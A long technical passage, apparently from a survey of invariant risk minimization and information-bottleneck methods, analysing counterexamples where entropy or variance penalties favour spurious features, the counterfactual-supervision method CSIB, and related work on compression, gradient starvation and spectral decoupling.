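With the linear constraint, IRM relies on $X_2$ even more than ERM does. The constraint produces two quadratic equations, as in the regression example, but here they have two solutions besides the ideal predictor and zero, and one of those two has the lowest training loss. That solution violates the full constraint because the average label when both copies equal 1 is 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other, so no fixed prediction is right in both. Adding environments where $X_2$ is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the outcome.

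All three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so they misclassify the same 10% of test cases. The failure is in their confidence, which affects the squared loss. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a coloured-digit version of this example, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM at test time.

Even with the full constraint, IRM can choose the wrong predictor when several invariant predictors exist. In another of their examples, each of two features supports its own invariant predictor. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM chooses the second predictor, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

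Sampling error can also make the method fail. In a version with three environments, the linear constraint yielded the ideal predictor when the probabilities were exact. When the error rates changed by at most half a percentage point, as they might through sampling, only the zero predictor satisfied the constraint. IB-IRM with an exact constraint would then have no solution, because its threshold is meant to exclude the zero predictor. A penalty of moderate strength tolerates such deviations, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its strength.

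### The reply and later work

Ahuja and colleagues concede that these criticisms apply to IB-IRM, because its practical version uses the IRMv1 penalty. They leave combining the bottleneck with other approximations of invariance to future work. For non-linear data, they suggest first recovering the latent features and then applying their linear method, but they note that known recovery techniques need strong assumptions.

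One of Kamath and colleagues' positive results is that if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments vary analytically (roughly, along a smooth curve whose whole shape can be worked out from any short stretch), then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that satisfy the full constraint. Ahuja and colleagues are more critical of this result, arguing that such shifts are a small part of those under which a causal predictor should keep working.

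Work from 2026 still treats the choice of environments as decisive. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, invariant training can fail if there are too few environments, if their labels do not reveal what changes, if the representation collapses to invariant but useless features, or if optimisation is poor. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM for text classification, builds training sets in which the spurious correlations differ in strength, because IRM depends on that variation. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, also construct their own environments, because ordinary reasoning datasets are not divided into suitable groups.

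Cheng et al. describe V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments, as more stable in practice than IRM's gradient penalty. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative theoretical results to this kind of penalty. Equalising risks can also favour the wrong predictor. In the regression example, the ideal predictor has an error of 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, while pooled least squares has 0.52 and 0.68, so a penalty on the difference would favour least squares.

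Some evidence suggests that the bottleneck makes IRM's penalty work more as intended. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) compared IB-IRM with several other approximations of IRM by measuring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a predictor is truly invariant, a given level of confidence should correspond to the same accuracy in every environment, even if the model is overconfident. IB-IRM had the most even calibration error across environments. This evidence is indirect because calibration error is averaged over confidence levels, so two environments can have the same average for different reasons. Yoshida and Naganuma also note that no approximation of IRM had generally surpassed well-tuned ERM in accuracy on new distributions.

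## Which spurious features can low entropy favour?

IB-ERM can select a spurious feature even when the invariant features are fully informative. Its guarantee assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise, and this noise raises their entropy. Deng and Jia changed the assumption and constructed two counterexamples in which the spurious feature has lower entropy than the invariant features.

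### When the invariant feature is the noisier one

In their first counterexample, the noise is in the invariant feature:

$$Z_{inv} = Z_{spu} + W.$$

The noise $W$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability in training, and −2 or 2 at test. The label is 1 when $Z_{inv}$ is positive, apart from random flips.

| Environment | $Z_{spu}$ | $Z_{inv}$ | Label before flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
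| Training 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Test | 1 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

The sign of $Z_{spu}$ gives the right label in both training environments. $Z_{spu}$ is constant within each environment, so its entropy there is 0, whereas any score that puts weight on $Z_{inv}$ has an entropy of 1 bit. IB-ERM therefore uses $Z_{spu}$ alone, and so does IB-IRM, because the same classifier is optimal in both environments. At test time this classifier always predicts 1 and is wrong half the time. Support overlap holds, since −1 and 3 both occur in training, and a classifier based on $Z_{inv}$ would have made only the errors due to label noise.

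Pooling the environments before measuring entropy does not help. $Z_{spu}$ then has 1 bit of entropy, while $Z_{inv}$ has four equally likely values and so 2 bits. The added noise is now in the invariant feature, so the entropy comparison in the proof for IB-ERM favours the spurious feature.

The example violates the theorem's premise that $Z_{spu} = A Z_{inv} + W'$, where $W'$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_{inv}$. Independence requires $A = 0$, but then $W'$ has mean −2 in one environment and 2 in the other. With $A = 1$, $W'$ has mean zero, but $Z_{inv}$ determines it completely.

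Nobody can check this premise from the training data. In the earlier example with eight scores, let $U$ be the four-valued feature and $V$ its noisy version. In the training data, $U$ and $V$ always have the same sign, which is the label. IB-ERM selects $U$, which is correct if $U$ is the invariant feature, as it was there. The training data would be the same if $V$ were the invariant feature, so IB-ERM would still select $U$ and would fail once $U$ and $V$ had different signs. Any other method that uses only these data must also fail in one of the two cases, even if the invariant feature never takes a new value.

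### When the spurious feature is a simple copy of the label

In the other counterexample, $Z_{inv}$ is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign determines the label without noise. The spurious feature is −1 for label 0 and 1 for label 1 in one training environment, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the other. Its sign is reversed at test time.

Within each environment, $Z_{spu}$ has 1 bit of entropy and $Z_{inv}$ has $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. Both predict the training labels perfectly, so IB-ERM and IB-IRM select $Z_{spu}$ for its lower entropy, and every test prediction is wrong. Pooling the environments raises the entropy of $Z_{spu}$ to 2 bits, which is still lower than that of $Z_{inv}$, so the selection doesn't change.

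The theorem's premise fails here because $Z_{spu}$ is a non-linear function of $Z_{inv}$, so the remainder $Z_{spu} - A Z_{inv}$ depends on $Z_{inv}$ for every $A$. Under the theorem, a spurious feature carries extra variation that an entropy penalty can target, but the label copy is coarser than the invariant features and varies less. Many real backgrounds may also be coarser, since "grass or sand" is a simpler description than the outline of an animal.

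IB-IRM accepts the copy because the loss is the error rate. If the labels were coded as −1 and 1 and the loss were squared error, the best prediction from $Z_{spu}$ alone would be $Z_{spu}$ in the first environment and $2Z_{spu}$ in the second, so IRM's constraint would exclude the copy.

*Conditional entropy minimization principle* adds to IRM a penalty on the representation's entropy given the label. This would not help in either counterexample, because the entropy of $Z_{spu}$ given the label is 0 within each environment, while that of $Z_{inv}$ is 1 bit in the first counterexample and 1.58 bits in the label-copy one.

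### What the two failures have in common

In both counterexamples, the spurious feature separates the training labels by itself and is simpler than the invariant feature. Deng and Jia prove more generally that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, whatever the risk threshold, if a flat boundary separates the spurious values that occur with label 1 from those that occur with label 0, and $Z_{spu}$ has lower entropy than $Z_{inv}$ in every training environment.

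For IB-ERM this is slightly too broad, because the method minimises the entropy of a score, not the joint entropy of the features. Suppose $Z_{inv}$ has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 and determines the label, while the second takes ten values at random and is irrelevant. Together they have 4.3 bits of entropy. Let $Z_{spu}$ be −2, −1, 1 or 2, always with the sign that matches the label, which gives it 2 bits. The theorem predicts failure, but IB-ERM can use the first coordinate alone, with a score entropy of 1 bit, while any error-free classifier that uses $Z_{spu}$ has at least 2 bits. The comparison should be between the lowest-entropy accurate score that ignores $Z_{spu}$ and the lowest-entropy accurate score that uses it.

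Deng and Jia argue that a spurious feature is likely to separate the labels completely in high dimensions, because a flat boundary in $o$ dimensions can usually split $o$ random points into any two groups. If each environment contributes one spurious value per label, separation is likely whenever the number of environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions. Real data contain many more points than this count allows for, because pictures from one environment do not all share one background. However, a training set with fewer pictures than dimensions is almost always separable.

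The entropy condition is plausible too. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) points out that in coloured MNIST the colour has lower entropy than the digit's shape, so a bottleneck alone may favour colour. It proposes adding an invariance term. This is reasonable for coloured MNIST because the colour's reliability differs between training environments, but it would not help with a spurious feature that always predicts the label correctly in training.

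Some later papers omit these limits when they describe the benefit of low entropy. Yoshida and Naganuma, for example, cite the 2021 theorem as proof that keeping the entropy small encourages a representation to capture invariant features and discard spurious ones, but the theorem supports this only for blurred spurious features.

### Asking for labels of altered inputs

Deng and Jia propose a method that obtains the missing information from a person. They call it the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), because it asks what the label would be if part of the input were different. It works as follows:

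1. Run IB-ERM on the training data with the risk threshold at $q$.
2. Divide the input into the directions that the learned representation uses and the perpendicular directions that it ignores. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, provides both.
3. Take one training example and make two artificial inputs from it. Both keep the ignored part of the example. In one of them every used component is set to $-M$, and in the other to $M$, where $M$ is a large number.
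4. Ask a person to label both inputs. If the labels differ, stop and return the classifier. If they are the same, the used directions must be spurious, so delete them from all the data and return to step 1.

After the first round, the algorithm restores the deleted components of the original example before requesting labels, so the person always receives a complete input.

In the label-copy example, the first round selects $Z_{spu}$. For a training example with $Z_{inv} = 3$ and $Z_{spu} = 1$, the artificial inputs have $Z_{inv} = 3$ and $Z_{spu} = \pm M$. Both have label 1, so the algorithm deletes $Z_{spu}$. The second round can use only $Z_{inv}$. The inputs with $Z_{inv} = \pm M$ have different labels, so the algorithm stops with the correct classifier after four label queries.

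The method can work with one training environment because it does not rely on differences between environments to identify the spurious feature. In the example with $U$ and $V$, no amount of training data shows which feature is invariant, but changing $U$ while holding $V$ fixed does. If the label changes, $U$ is the invariant feature.

The method needs few labels, since each round uses two and either ends the search or removes at least one dimension. Finding examples that a person can label is harder, because a large step along a direction in pixel space rarely produces a recognisable picture, and a picture of an animal against a background far outside the training range may not exist. The method is more practical where someone can change one factor and observe the result, as in a simulator or a laboratory, or where an image generator can replace the background without changing the animal.

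### What the method guarantees

Deng and Jia state a guarantee that covers the spurious features in the original theorem and both counterexamples, provided that label copies separate the training labels. The invariant features must still be bounded and strictly separable. The guarantee replaces support overlap with their weaker condition, under which the invariant-feature classifiers that perform best in training also perform best at test.

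A two-dimensional example shows how much further this condition reaches. Suppose the training values $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ have label 1, their negatives have label 0, and classifiers have no intercept. Every error-free classifier then also assigns label 1 to $(10,15)$, because this point is $5 \times (1,1) + 5 \times (1,2)$ and a sum of positive scores is positive. The same is true of every point in the wedge between the two training directions, at any distance from the origin. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(2.5,-1)$ both fit the training data but disagree on $(1,3)$, which lies outside the wedge. The impossibility theorem depends on such points, and the weaker condition excludes them.

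The guarantee also needs the features to be mixed by a map that preserves right angles. Suppose the learner observes $X_1 = Z_{inv}$ and $X_2 = Z_{inv} + Z_{spu}$, and IB-ERM selects $Z_{spu} = X_2 - X_1$. To change this difference without changing the perpendicular component, the algorithm has to raise $X_2$ and lower $X_1$ by the same amount. This also changes $Z_{inv}$, so the labels differ and the algorithm keeps the spurious classifier. An orthogonal mixing matrix (a rotation or reflection) avoids the problem, but the general model allows any invertible matrix.

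IB-ERM can also fail by selecting a mixture of the invariant and spurious features. Let $Z_{spu}$ be −2 or 2 with equal probability, and let $Z_{inv} = Z_{spu} + W$, where $W$ is independently −3 or 3, also equally likely. Then $Z_{inv}$ takes the values −5, −1, 1 and 5 and has 2 bits of entropy. The sign of $Z_{spu}$ predicts the wrong label half the time. But the difference $Z_{inv} - Z_{spu}$ equals $W$, which always has the right sign and has only 1 bit of entropy, so IB-ERM selects it. Changing this difference changes $Z_{inv}$ and with it the label, so the algorithm stops. The returned classifier gives an input with $Z_{inv} = 5$ and $Z_{spu} = 10$ a score of −5, which has the wrong sign. The theorem explicitly requires separable spurious features only for label copies, but the method seems to need that condition, or something like it, in the other setting too.

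### The experiments

Deng and Jia tested the method on three synthetic datasets, each with five invariant and five spurious dimensions. The first adapts the cow and camel problem, and its invariant features have lower entropy than its spurious ones. The other two extend the counterexamples. Each dataset also has a version in which a matrix mixes the features. The table gives average test errors after training on three environments.

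| Dataset | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 45% | 45% | 22% | 23% | 22% |
| Cows and camels, mixed | 45% | 45% | 41% | 27% | 41% |
| Noisier invariant features | 40% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Noisier invariant features, mixed | 50% | 37% | 50% | 34% | 10% |
| Label copy | 18% | 21% | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| Label copy, mixed | 18% | 8% | 50% | 43% | 1% |

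The label-copy rows are the clearest evidence that minimising entropy can do harm. Adding the bottleneck raised ERM's error from 18% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In this dataset the invariant features separate the classes by a much wider margin than the spurious ones. Gradient descent tends to favour wide margins, which helped ERM, but the entropy penalty made the classifier rely more on the simpler, spurious features.

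CSIB corrected most of these errors, though less reliably than the theorem suggests. With one training environment, its error was 0% on the unmixed data with noisier invariant features, but 21% on the mixed label-copy data, where ERM had 17% and IRM 9%. Results varied widely between runs, although the best run on each of the four datasets derived from the counterexamples reached zero error. Deng and Jia attribute the remaining errors to using variance instead of entropy during training.

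The comparison is also uneven, because only CSIB receives the extra labels, which would help other methods too. In the label-copy example, suppose the training set also includes the two artificial inputs with $Z_{inv} = 3$ and $Z_{spu} = \pm M$, both with label 1. An error-free classifier with invariant weight $a$ and spurious weight $s$ must satisfy $3a \ge |s|M$. For $M = 1000$, $|s|$ can be at most 0.3% of $a$, even under plain ERM. A fairer test would give every method the same labels. The entropy step would still help choose which part of the input to alter.

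They also tested the methods on AC-CMNIST, the original coloured-digit task. CSIB reached 60% accuracy, against 44% for IB-IRM, 20% for IRM and 10% for both ERM and IB-ERM. Since colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time at test, ERM and IB-ERM had evidently learned little besides colour. The theory does not cover this result, because the invariant features in this task are only partially informative and colour does not separate the labels. CSIB's accuracy is still 15 points below the 75% that a perfect digit classifier would achieve.

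### Compression and shortcuts in later work

Research in 2026 has returned to the link between compression and generalisation, mostly using minimum description length as the measure of simplicity. This measure adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the labels given that model. It therefore includes the complexity of the rule, whereas IB-ERM measures only the variety of the rule's outputs.

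Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, estimate a model's description length from its training process. They train on growing portions of the data, predict the next labels each time, and add up the extra bits needed to encode those labels compared with using the final model. The total is small if the network learns quickly. In image classification, it correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance, but their guarantee applies to new examples from the same distribution. A shortcut that a network learns quickly also has a short description, and it generalises well until the distribution changes.

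Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the same kind of estimate to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. Let $L$ be the cost of describing a model and $D$ the extra bits it needs per label. A learner that minimises the total description switches from the shortcut to the robust rule when the number of training examples exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{L_{robust} - L_{shortcut}}{D_{shortcut} - D_{robust}}.$$

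Suppose the robust rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong 10% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per label, so the preference switches to the robust rule after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is wrong 1% of the time, the switch takes about 12,400 examples. If it is never wrong in training, as in both of Deng and Jia's counterexamples, there are no errors to correct and the preference never switches.

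To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and varied how reliable and how complex the competing features were. The predicted and observed points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. The preference for simplicity helped when the most predictive feature was a set of arbitrary watermarks specific to each environment. Digit shape, the invariant feature, was simpler than the watermarks, so compression led networks to rely on it at intermediate dataset sizes, and they moved to the watermarks only with more data.

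More favourable results for compression tend to assume that the shortcut has exceptions. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) focuses on tasks where the invariant features predict the training labels perfectly and the spurious ones do not. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), the task is to predict whether the sum of a list of integers is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest integer is odd or even. Robust generalisation was substantially more likely when the shortcut was right for 90% of training examples than when it was right for 50%, but only in models with enough capacity. The proposed explanation is that the network soon fits the examples that agree with the shortcut, and their gradients vanish. The remaining tenth contradict the shortcut, so the network can still learn the real rule from them.

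## What replaces entropy in practice, and what does that change?

Nobody can easily minimise the differential entropy of a network's output, because it depends on the output's density, which changes at every training step. Ahuja and colleagues therefore train with the variance of the output instead. Their practical loss for IB-ERM is

$$\bar{R}(\Phi) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average training risk, $\Phi$ is the output and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. IB-IRM adds the IRMv1 gradient penalty. The theorem for IB-ERM does not cover this loss, because it concerns entropy, the error rate and an exact risk threshold. Variance also behaves differently from entropy. It can reject a spurious feature that entropy would select, and the reverse.

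### From entropy to variance

The derivation has four steps:

1. Replace the risk threshold with a weighted sum, risk plus $\nu$ times entropy, and merge the final classifier into $\Phi$ so that $\Phi$ is the score itself.
2. Replace the average entropy within environments with the entropy of the pooled data, which is at least as large.
3. Replace the pooled entropy with an upper bound. Among all continuous variables with the same variance, the normal distribution has the greatest entropy, so in nats
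$$h(\Phi) \le \tfrac12 \ln\big(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\big).$$
4. Replace this bound with the variance, since the two rise and fall together.

The last step looks informal, but a standard inequality supports it. Since $\ln v \le v - 1$ for every positive $v$,

$$\nu\,h(\Phi) \le \frac{\nu}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + \frac{\nu}{2}\ln(2\pi).$$

With $\gamma = \nu/2$, the practical loss is therefore an upper bound on risk plus weighted entropy, apart from a constant.

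The third step comes from Kirsch and colleagues, who proposed three penalties for a network's representation: the logarithm of its variance, that logarithm within each class, and its mean squared length. They combined each with added noise. The logarithmic penalties need the noise because they fall without limit as the variance approaches zero. Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance itself, which cannot fall below zero, so they leave the noise out.

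The bound can be very loose. Suppose a score is spread evenly within 0.05 of either −1 or 1. Its entropy is $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.6$ nats, while the bound is about 1.4 nats. Narrowing the two clusters lowers the entropy without limit but hardly changes the variance, which depends mostly on the distance between the clusters.

Variance can even rank two classifiers in the opposite order to entropy. In the two-feature example, shape $X_{inv}$ and landscape $X_{spu}$ agree 90% of the time. The score $X_{inv}$ has a variance of 1 and an entropy of 1 bit, while the score $\tfrac23 X_{inv} + \tfrac13 X_{spu}$ has a lower variance, 0.91, but a higher entropy, 1.47 bits. The variance penalty can still exclude the landscape feature, but only in combination with a loss that rewards confident scores.

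### One training step

For a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data, the method works as follows:

1. Draw examples from every training environment and run them through the network.
2. Compute the average prediction loss, usually cross-entropy.
3. At the penalised layer, compute the variance of each coordinate across the batch, and average over the coordinates.
4. Multiply this variance by $\gamma$, add it to the prediction loss, and update the network's weights by gradient descent.

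IB-ERM does not require environment labels if the variance is computed over the pooled batch. The pooled variance equals the average variance within environments plus the variance of the environments' means, so penalising it also penalises a feature whose average differs between environments. Ahuja and colleagues report that the pooled and within-environment versions worked equally well. They used the within-environment version for their camera-trap images.

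The penalty applied to the 256 outputs of the second-to-last layer in the coloured-digit tasks, and to the 2,048 outputs of a pretrained network for the camera traps. Adding the variances of a layer's coordinates ignores any correlation between them, so two identical coordinates count twice, although the second adds no information.

The theory gives no value for $\gamma$. For the coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues searched 25 values between 0.1 and 18,000. In an experiment on photographs of objects with coloured backgrounds, they fixed the final value at 1 and raised $\gamma$ gradually to that value over the first 200 passes through the data.

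Rescaling can shrink a variance penalty on a hidden layer without changing which features the network uses. Halving every activation and doubling the final weights keeps the predictions the same but cuts the variance to a quarter. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as desired.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, limits this. Suppose the layer has one activation $\phi$, the final weight is $w$, and the score is $f = w\phi$. With weight decay of strength $\eta$ on $w$, the cheapest way to produce a given score costs

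$$\min_w \left[\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{w^2} + \eta w^2\right] = 2\sqrt{\gamma\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

Together, the two penalties therefore act on the standard deviation of the score. The experiment on AC-CMNIST, the original coloured-digit task, used weight decay, but the one on CS-CMNIST, where the labels do not flip, did not. The loophole was therefore open in principle on CS-CMNIST, although 2,000 training steps may have been too few to exploit it. The noise that Kirsch and colleagues add to the representation also closes the loophole.

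### Equal margins

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when it acts on the score. Write the label $Y$ as −1 or 1, so that an example's margin is $m = Y f$, the score in favour of the correct label. In the two-feature example the average score is zero, so the variance is simply the average of $m^2$. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, a common stand-in for the error rate, each example contributes

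$$e^{-m} + \gamma m^2.$$

This is lowest where $e^{-m} = 2\gamma m$. For $\gamma = 0.1$ the solution is $m \approx 1.33$. A larger margin is worse, because the penalty then grows faster than the loss falls.

A classifier with weights $a$ on shape and $b$ on landscape has margin $a + b$ when the features agree and $a - b$ when they disagree. Both margins equal 1.33 if $a = 1.33$ and $b = 0$. Every example then has its lowest possible loss, so no other classifier can do as well. This solution is the same whether the features agree 60% or 99% of the time.

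Weight decay gives a different result. Its penalty is

$$\gamma(a^2 + b^2) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\big[(a+b)^2 + (a-b)^2\big],$$

which weights the two margins equally, however rare one of the combinations is. With 90% agreement and $\gamma = 0.1$, the best margins satisfy

$$0.9\,e^{-(a+b)} = 0.1\,(a+b), \qquad 0.1\,e^{-(a-b)} = 0.1\,(a-b).$$

The margins are 1.68 for the common pictures and 0.57 for the rare ones, which gives weights of about (1.12, 0.56). The rare pictures contribute too little to the loss to justify raising their margin. The result is again $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$, up to scale, which mislabels a cow in extreme desert.

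Reducing weight decay helps, but the improvement is very slow. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls from 0.50 at $\gamma = 0.1$ to 0.21 at $\gamma = 0.001$ and 0.10 at $\gamma = 10^{-6}$.

Variance has another advantage over weight decay when the learner observes mixtures of the latent features. The way the input encodes those features affects the length of the weight vector but not the variance of a score. Ahuja and colleagues note that their negative result for ERM also holds with weight decay.

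### When does the spurious weight vanish?

The two-feature result extends to many other cases. Suppose that the invariant features are fully informative and that, in the pooled training data, the average of the spurious features at each invariant value is linear:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{spu} \mid Z_{inv}] = A Z_{inv}.$$

Take any score $f = a \cdot Z_{inv} + s \cdot Z_{spu}$ and replace it with its average given the invariant features,

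$$\bar f = \mathbb{E}[f \mid Z_{inv}] = (a + A^\top s)\cdot Z_{inv}.$$

This is a linear score that ignores the spurious features. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The exponential and logistic losses are convex, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Yf) \mid Z_{inv}, Y] \ge \ell(Y \bar f).$$

Full informativeness matters here because it means that the label provides no further information about $Z_{spu}$ once $Z_{inv}$ is known. (In the earlier regression example, where this fails, the penalty does little more than rescale the least-squares predictor.) The variance also falls, because

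$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid Z_{inv})\big].$$

The last term is positive unless $Z_{inv}$ completely determines $s \cdot Z_{spu}$. If $Z_{inv}$ completely determines no non-zero combination of this form, every minimiser has $s = 0$ for any $\gamma > 0$.

This argument needs a weaker assumption about the data than the entropy theorem does. The spurious noise can depend on the invariant features as long as its average is zero at each value of those features. The earlier example, where $Z_{spu}$ differs from $Z_{inv}$ only at ±2, meets this condition, so the variance penalty selects $Z_{inv}$ there, whereas entropy favours $Z_{spu}$.

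The same argument shows why weight decay fails, since replacing $f$ with $\bar f$ can lengthen the weight vector. In the two-feature example, $A = 0.8$, so the replacement for (1.12, 0.56) is (1.57, 0), and the squared length rises from 1.57 to 2.46.

With noisy labels and unlimited data, the variance penalty may not be needed at all. Suppose 10% of the labels in the two-feature example flip. The logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, averaged over correct and flipped labels, is lowest at a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for every picture, so ordinary training gives the weights (2.2, 0). This is consistent with the theorem that ERM fails, because the theorem concerns the error rate, not the logistic loss. When the labels are clean and separable, larger weights always lower the logistic loss, so it has no minimum unless the penalty is added.

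A classifier with zero spurious weight can still mislabel examples, even in training. Suppose $Z_{inv}$ has two coordinates. Of the examples with label 1, 49.5% are at (1, 0), 49.5% at (0, 1) and 1% at (1, −2). The examples with label 0 are their mirror images. The weights (3, 1) classify everything correctly. But training with the exponential loss and $\gamma = 0.1$ gives weights of about (1.44, 1.13), because the gain from nearly equal margins on the common examples outweighs the loss on the rare ones. The score at (1, −2) is then about −0.8, so the examples there are misclassified. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.001 corrects the error.

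### Where variance does worse than entropy

The penalty can make a classifier rely on the spurious feature when that feature's average is not linear in $Z_{inv}$. For example, let $|Z_{inv}|$ be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let the label be the sign of $Z_{inv}$. The spurious feature equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Its average is 0.8 when $Z_{inv}$ is 1 or 3 and −0.8 when $Z_{inv}$ is −1 or −3, so the average is not linear in $Z_{inv}$.

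A classifier that uses $Z_{inv}$ alone has margins in the ratio 1 to 3, which the variance penalty discourages. The spurious copy $Z_{spu}$ has the same size for all examples, so adding it makes most of the margins more equal. With the exponential loss and $\gamma = 0.1$, the weights on $(Z_{inv}, Z_{spu})$ are about (0.43, 0.38). Weight decay of the same strength gives about (0.98, 0.45), which relies less on the copy relative to $Z_{inv}$. A shift in $Z_{spu}$ from −1 to −1.2 at test is enough to make the variance-penalised classifier mislabel an input with $Z_{inv} = 1$.

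Minimising entropy would have selected the right classifier here, because $Z_{inv}$ has 2 bits of entropy, while any error-free score that also uses the copy has 2.47.

A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the problem. At $\gamma = 0.001$, the ratio of the weights falls from 0.88 to about 0.3. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the smallest margins dominate the exponential loss, and the classifier approaches the one with the least variance among those whose margins all exceed a fixed minimum. In this example, that classifier uses only $Z_{inv}$. This limit is the variance counterpart of the minimum-margin constraint that repaired the proof for continuous features.

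In Deng and Jia's first counterexample, no choice of $\gamma$ helps. The spurious feature is always −2 or 2 in training and has the same sign as the label, so a classifier that uses only this feature has equal margins on all training examples and exactly minimises the loss.

### Faster learning

Without a penalty, gradient descent approaches the ideal classifier in the two-feature example very slowly, and Nagarajan and colleagues showed why. At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the first step follows the average of $Y$ times the input, which is (1, 0.8) when the features agree 90% of the time. The classifier therefore gives weight to the spurious feature from the first step. The gradients shrink as the loss falls, so later steps take exponentially long to correct this.

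With the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, the margins after training time $t$ have an exact formula. Let $p$ be the rate of agreement. Starting from zero weights, the margins are

$$a + b = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad a - b = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

For $p = 0.9$, the spurious weight $b$ rises towards $\tfrac12 \ln 9 \approx 1.1$ and never falls. The classifier improves only because the invariant weight $a$ keeps growing, roughly as $\ln t$. For the ratio $b/a$ to reach 0.001, $t$ would have to be about $10^{477}$.

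Nagarajan and colleagues also isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication does not change the maximum-margin classifier, but on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature.

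The variance penalty speeds up learning because the margins approach a finite limit. This limit, $m^*$, is the margin at which $e^{-m} = 2\gamma m$. Ahuja and colleagues prove that gradient descent with the penalty brings the ratio $|b/a|$ down to $\epsilon$ within time

$$\frac{m^*}{2(1-p)\,\epsilon}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.58$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives a time of about 2,600. The theorem bounds the ratio at that time to at most 0.001 for the penalised classifier and at least 0.09 for ERM. The exact ratio for ERM at that time is 0.15, and the penalised classifier reaches 0.001 much earlier, at a time of about 17, so the theorem understates its advantage in this case.

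For very small $\gamma$, however, the stated time is too short. The proof shows that the speed of convergence is proportional to $e^{-m^*} + 2\gamma$, but its final formula omits this factor. At $\gamma = 0.58$ the factor is 1.76, so the stated time is still long enough. The factor falls below 1 when $\gamma$ is less than about 0.28. With $\gamma = 10^{-5}$ and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a time of about 43,300, but the ratio at that time is actually 0.013, which is 13 times the guaranteed value.

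A corrected bound follows from the convexity of $e^{-m}$. Both margins come within $\delta$ of $m^*$ by time

$$\frac{\ln(m^*/\delta)}{2(1-p)\,(e^{-m^*} + 2\gamma)}.$$

This keeps the missing factor and depends only logarithmically on the required precision. The theorem's main conclusion, that the penalty makes learning much faster, still holds for moderate $\gamma$. The proof covers only the two-feature example with IB-ERM, and Ahuja and colleagues leave the combination with IRM's penalty to future work.

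### Penalising the squared output

A nearly identical penalty had appeared a year earlier, with a different justification, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues studied networks that learn one predictive feature and neglect others because examples they already classify correctly produce little gradient. In one demonstration, they shifted two curved clusters of points just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network then relied on the horizontal coordinate and almost ignored the vertical one.

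Their remedy, called spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared output:

$$\sum_i \ln\big(1 + e^{-y_i f_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_i^2.$$

Their analysis approximates a very wide network by a function that is linear in its weights. It follows a quantity $\alpha_i$ for each training example, which at the end of training equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Under weight decay, the equation for one $\alpha_i$ involves all the others. Under spectral decoupling, it becomes

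$$\dot\alpha_i = \eta\left(\ln\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every example now follows the same equation independently, so all of them end with the same $\alpha$ and therefore the same margin.

Ahuja and colleagues want the network to discard features, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues want it to learn features it would otherwise neglect. Both can be right about particular datasets, since equalising the margins may require discarding features or adding them. Equalising them removes the landscape in the two-feature example, but brings in the spurious copy in the example with $|Z_{inv}|$ equal to 1 or 3.

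The squared output differs from the variance when the average score is not zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathrm{Var}(f) + (\mathbb{E}[f])^2.$$

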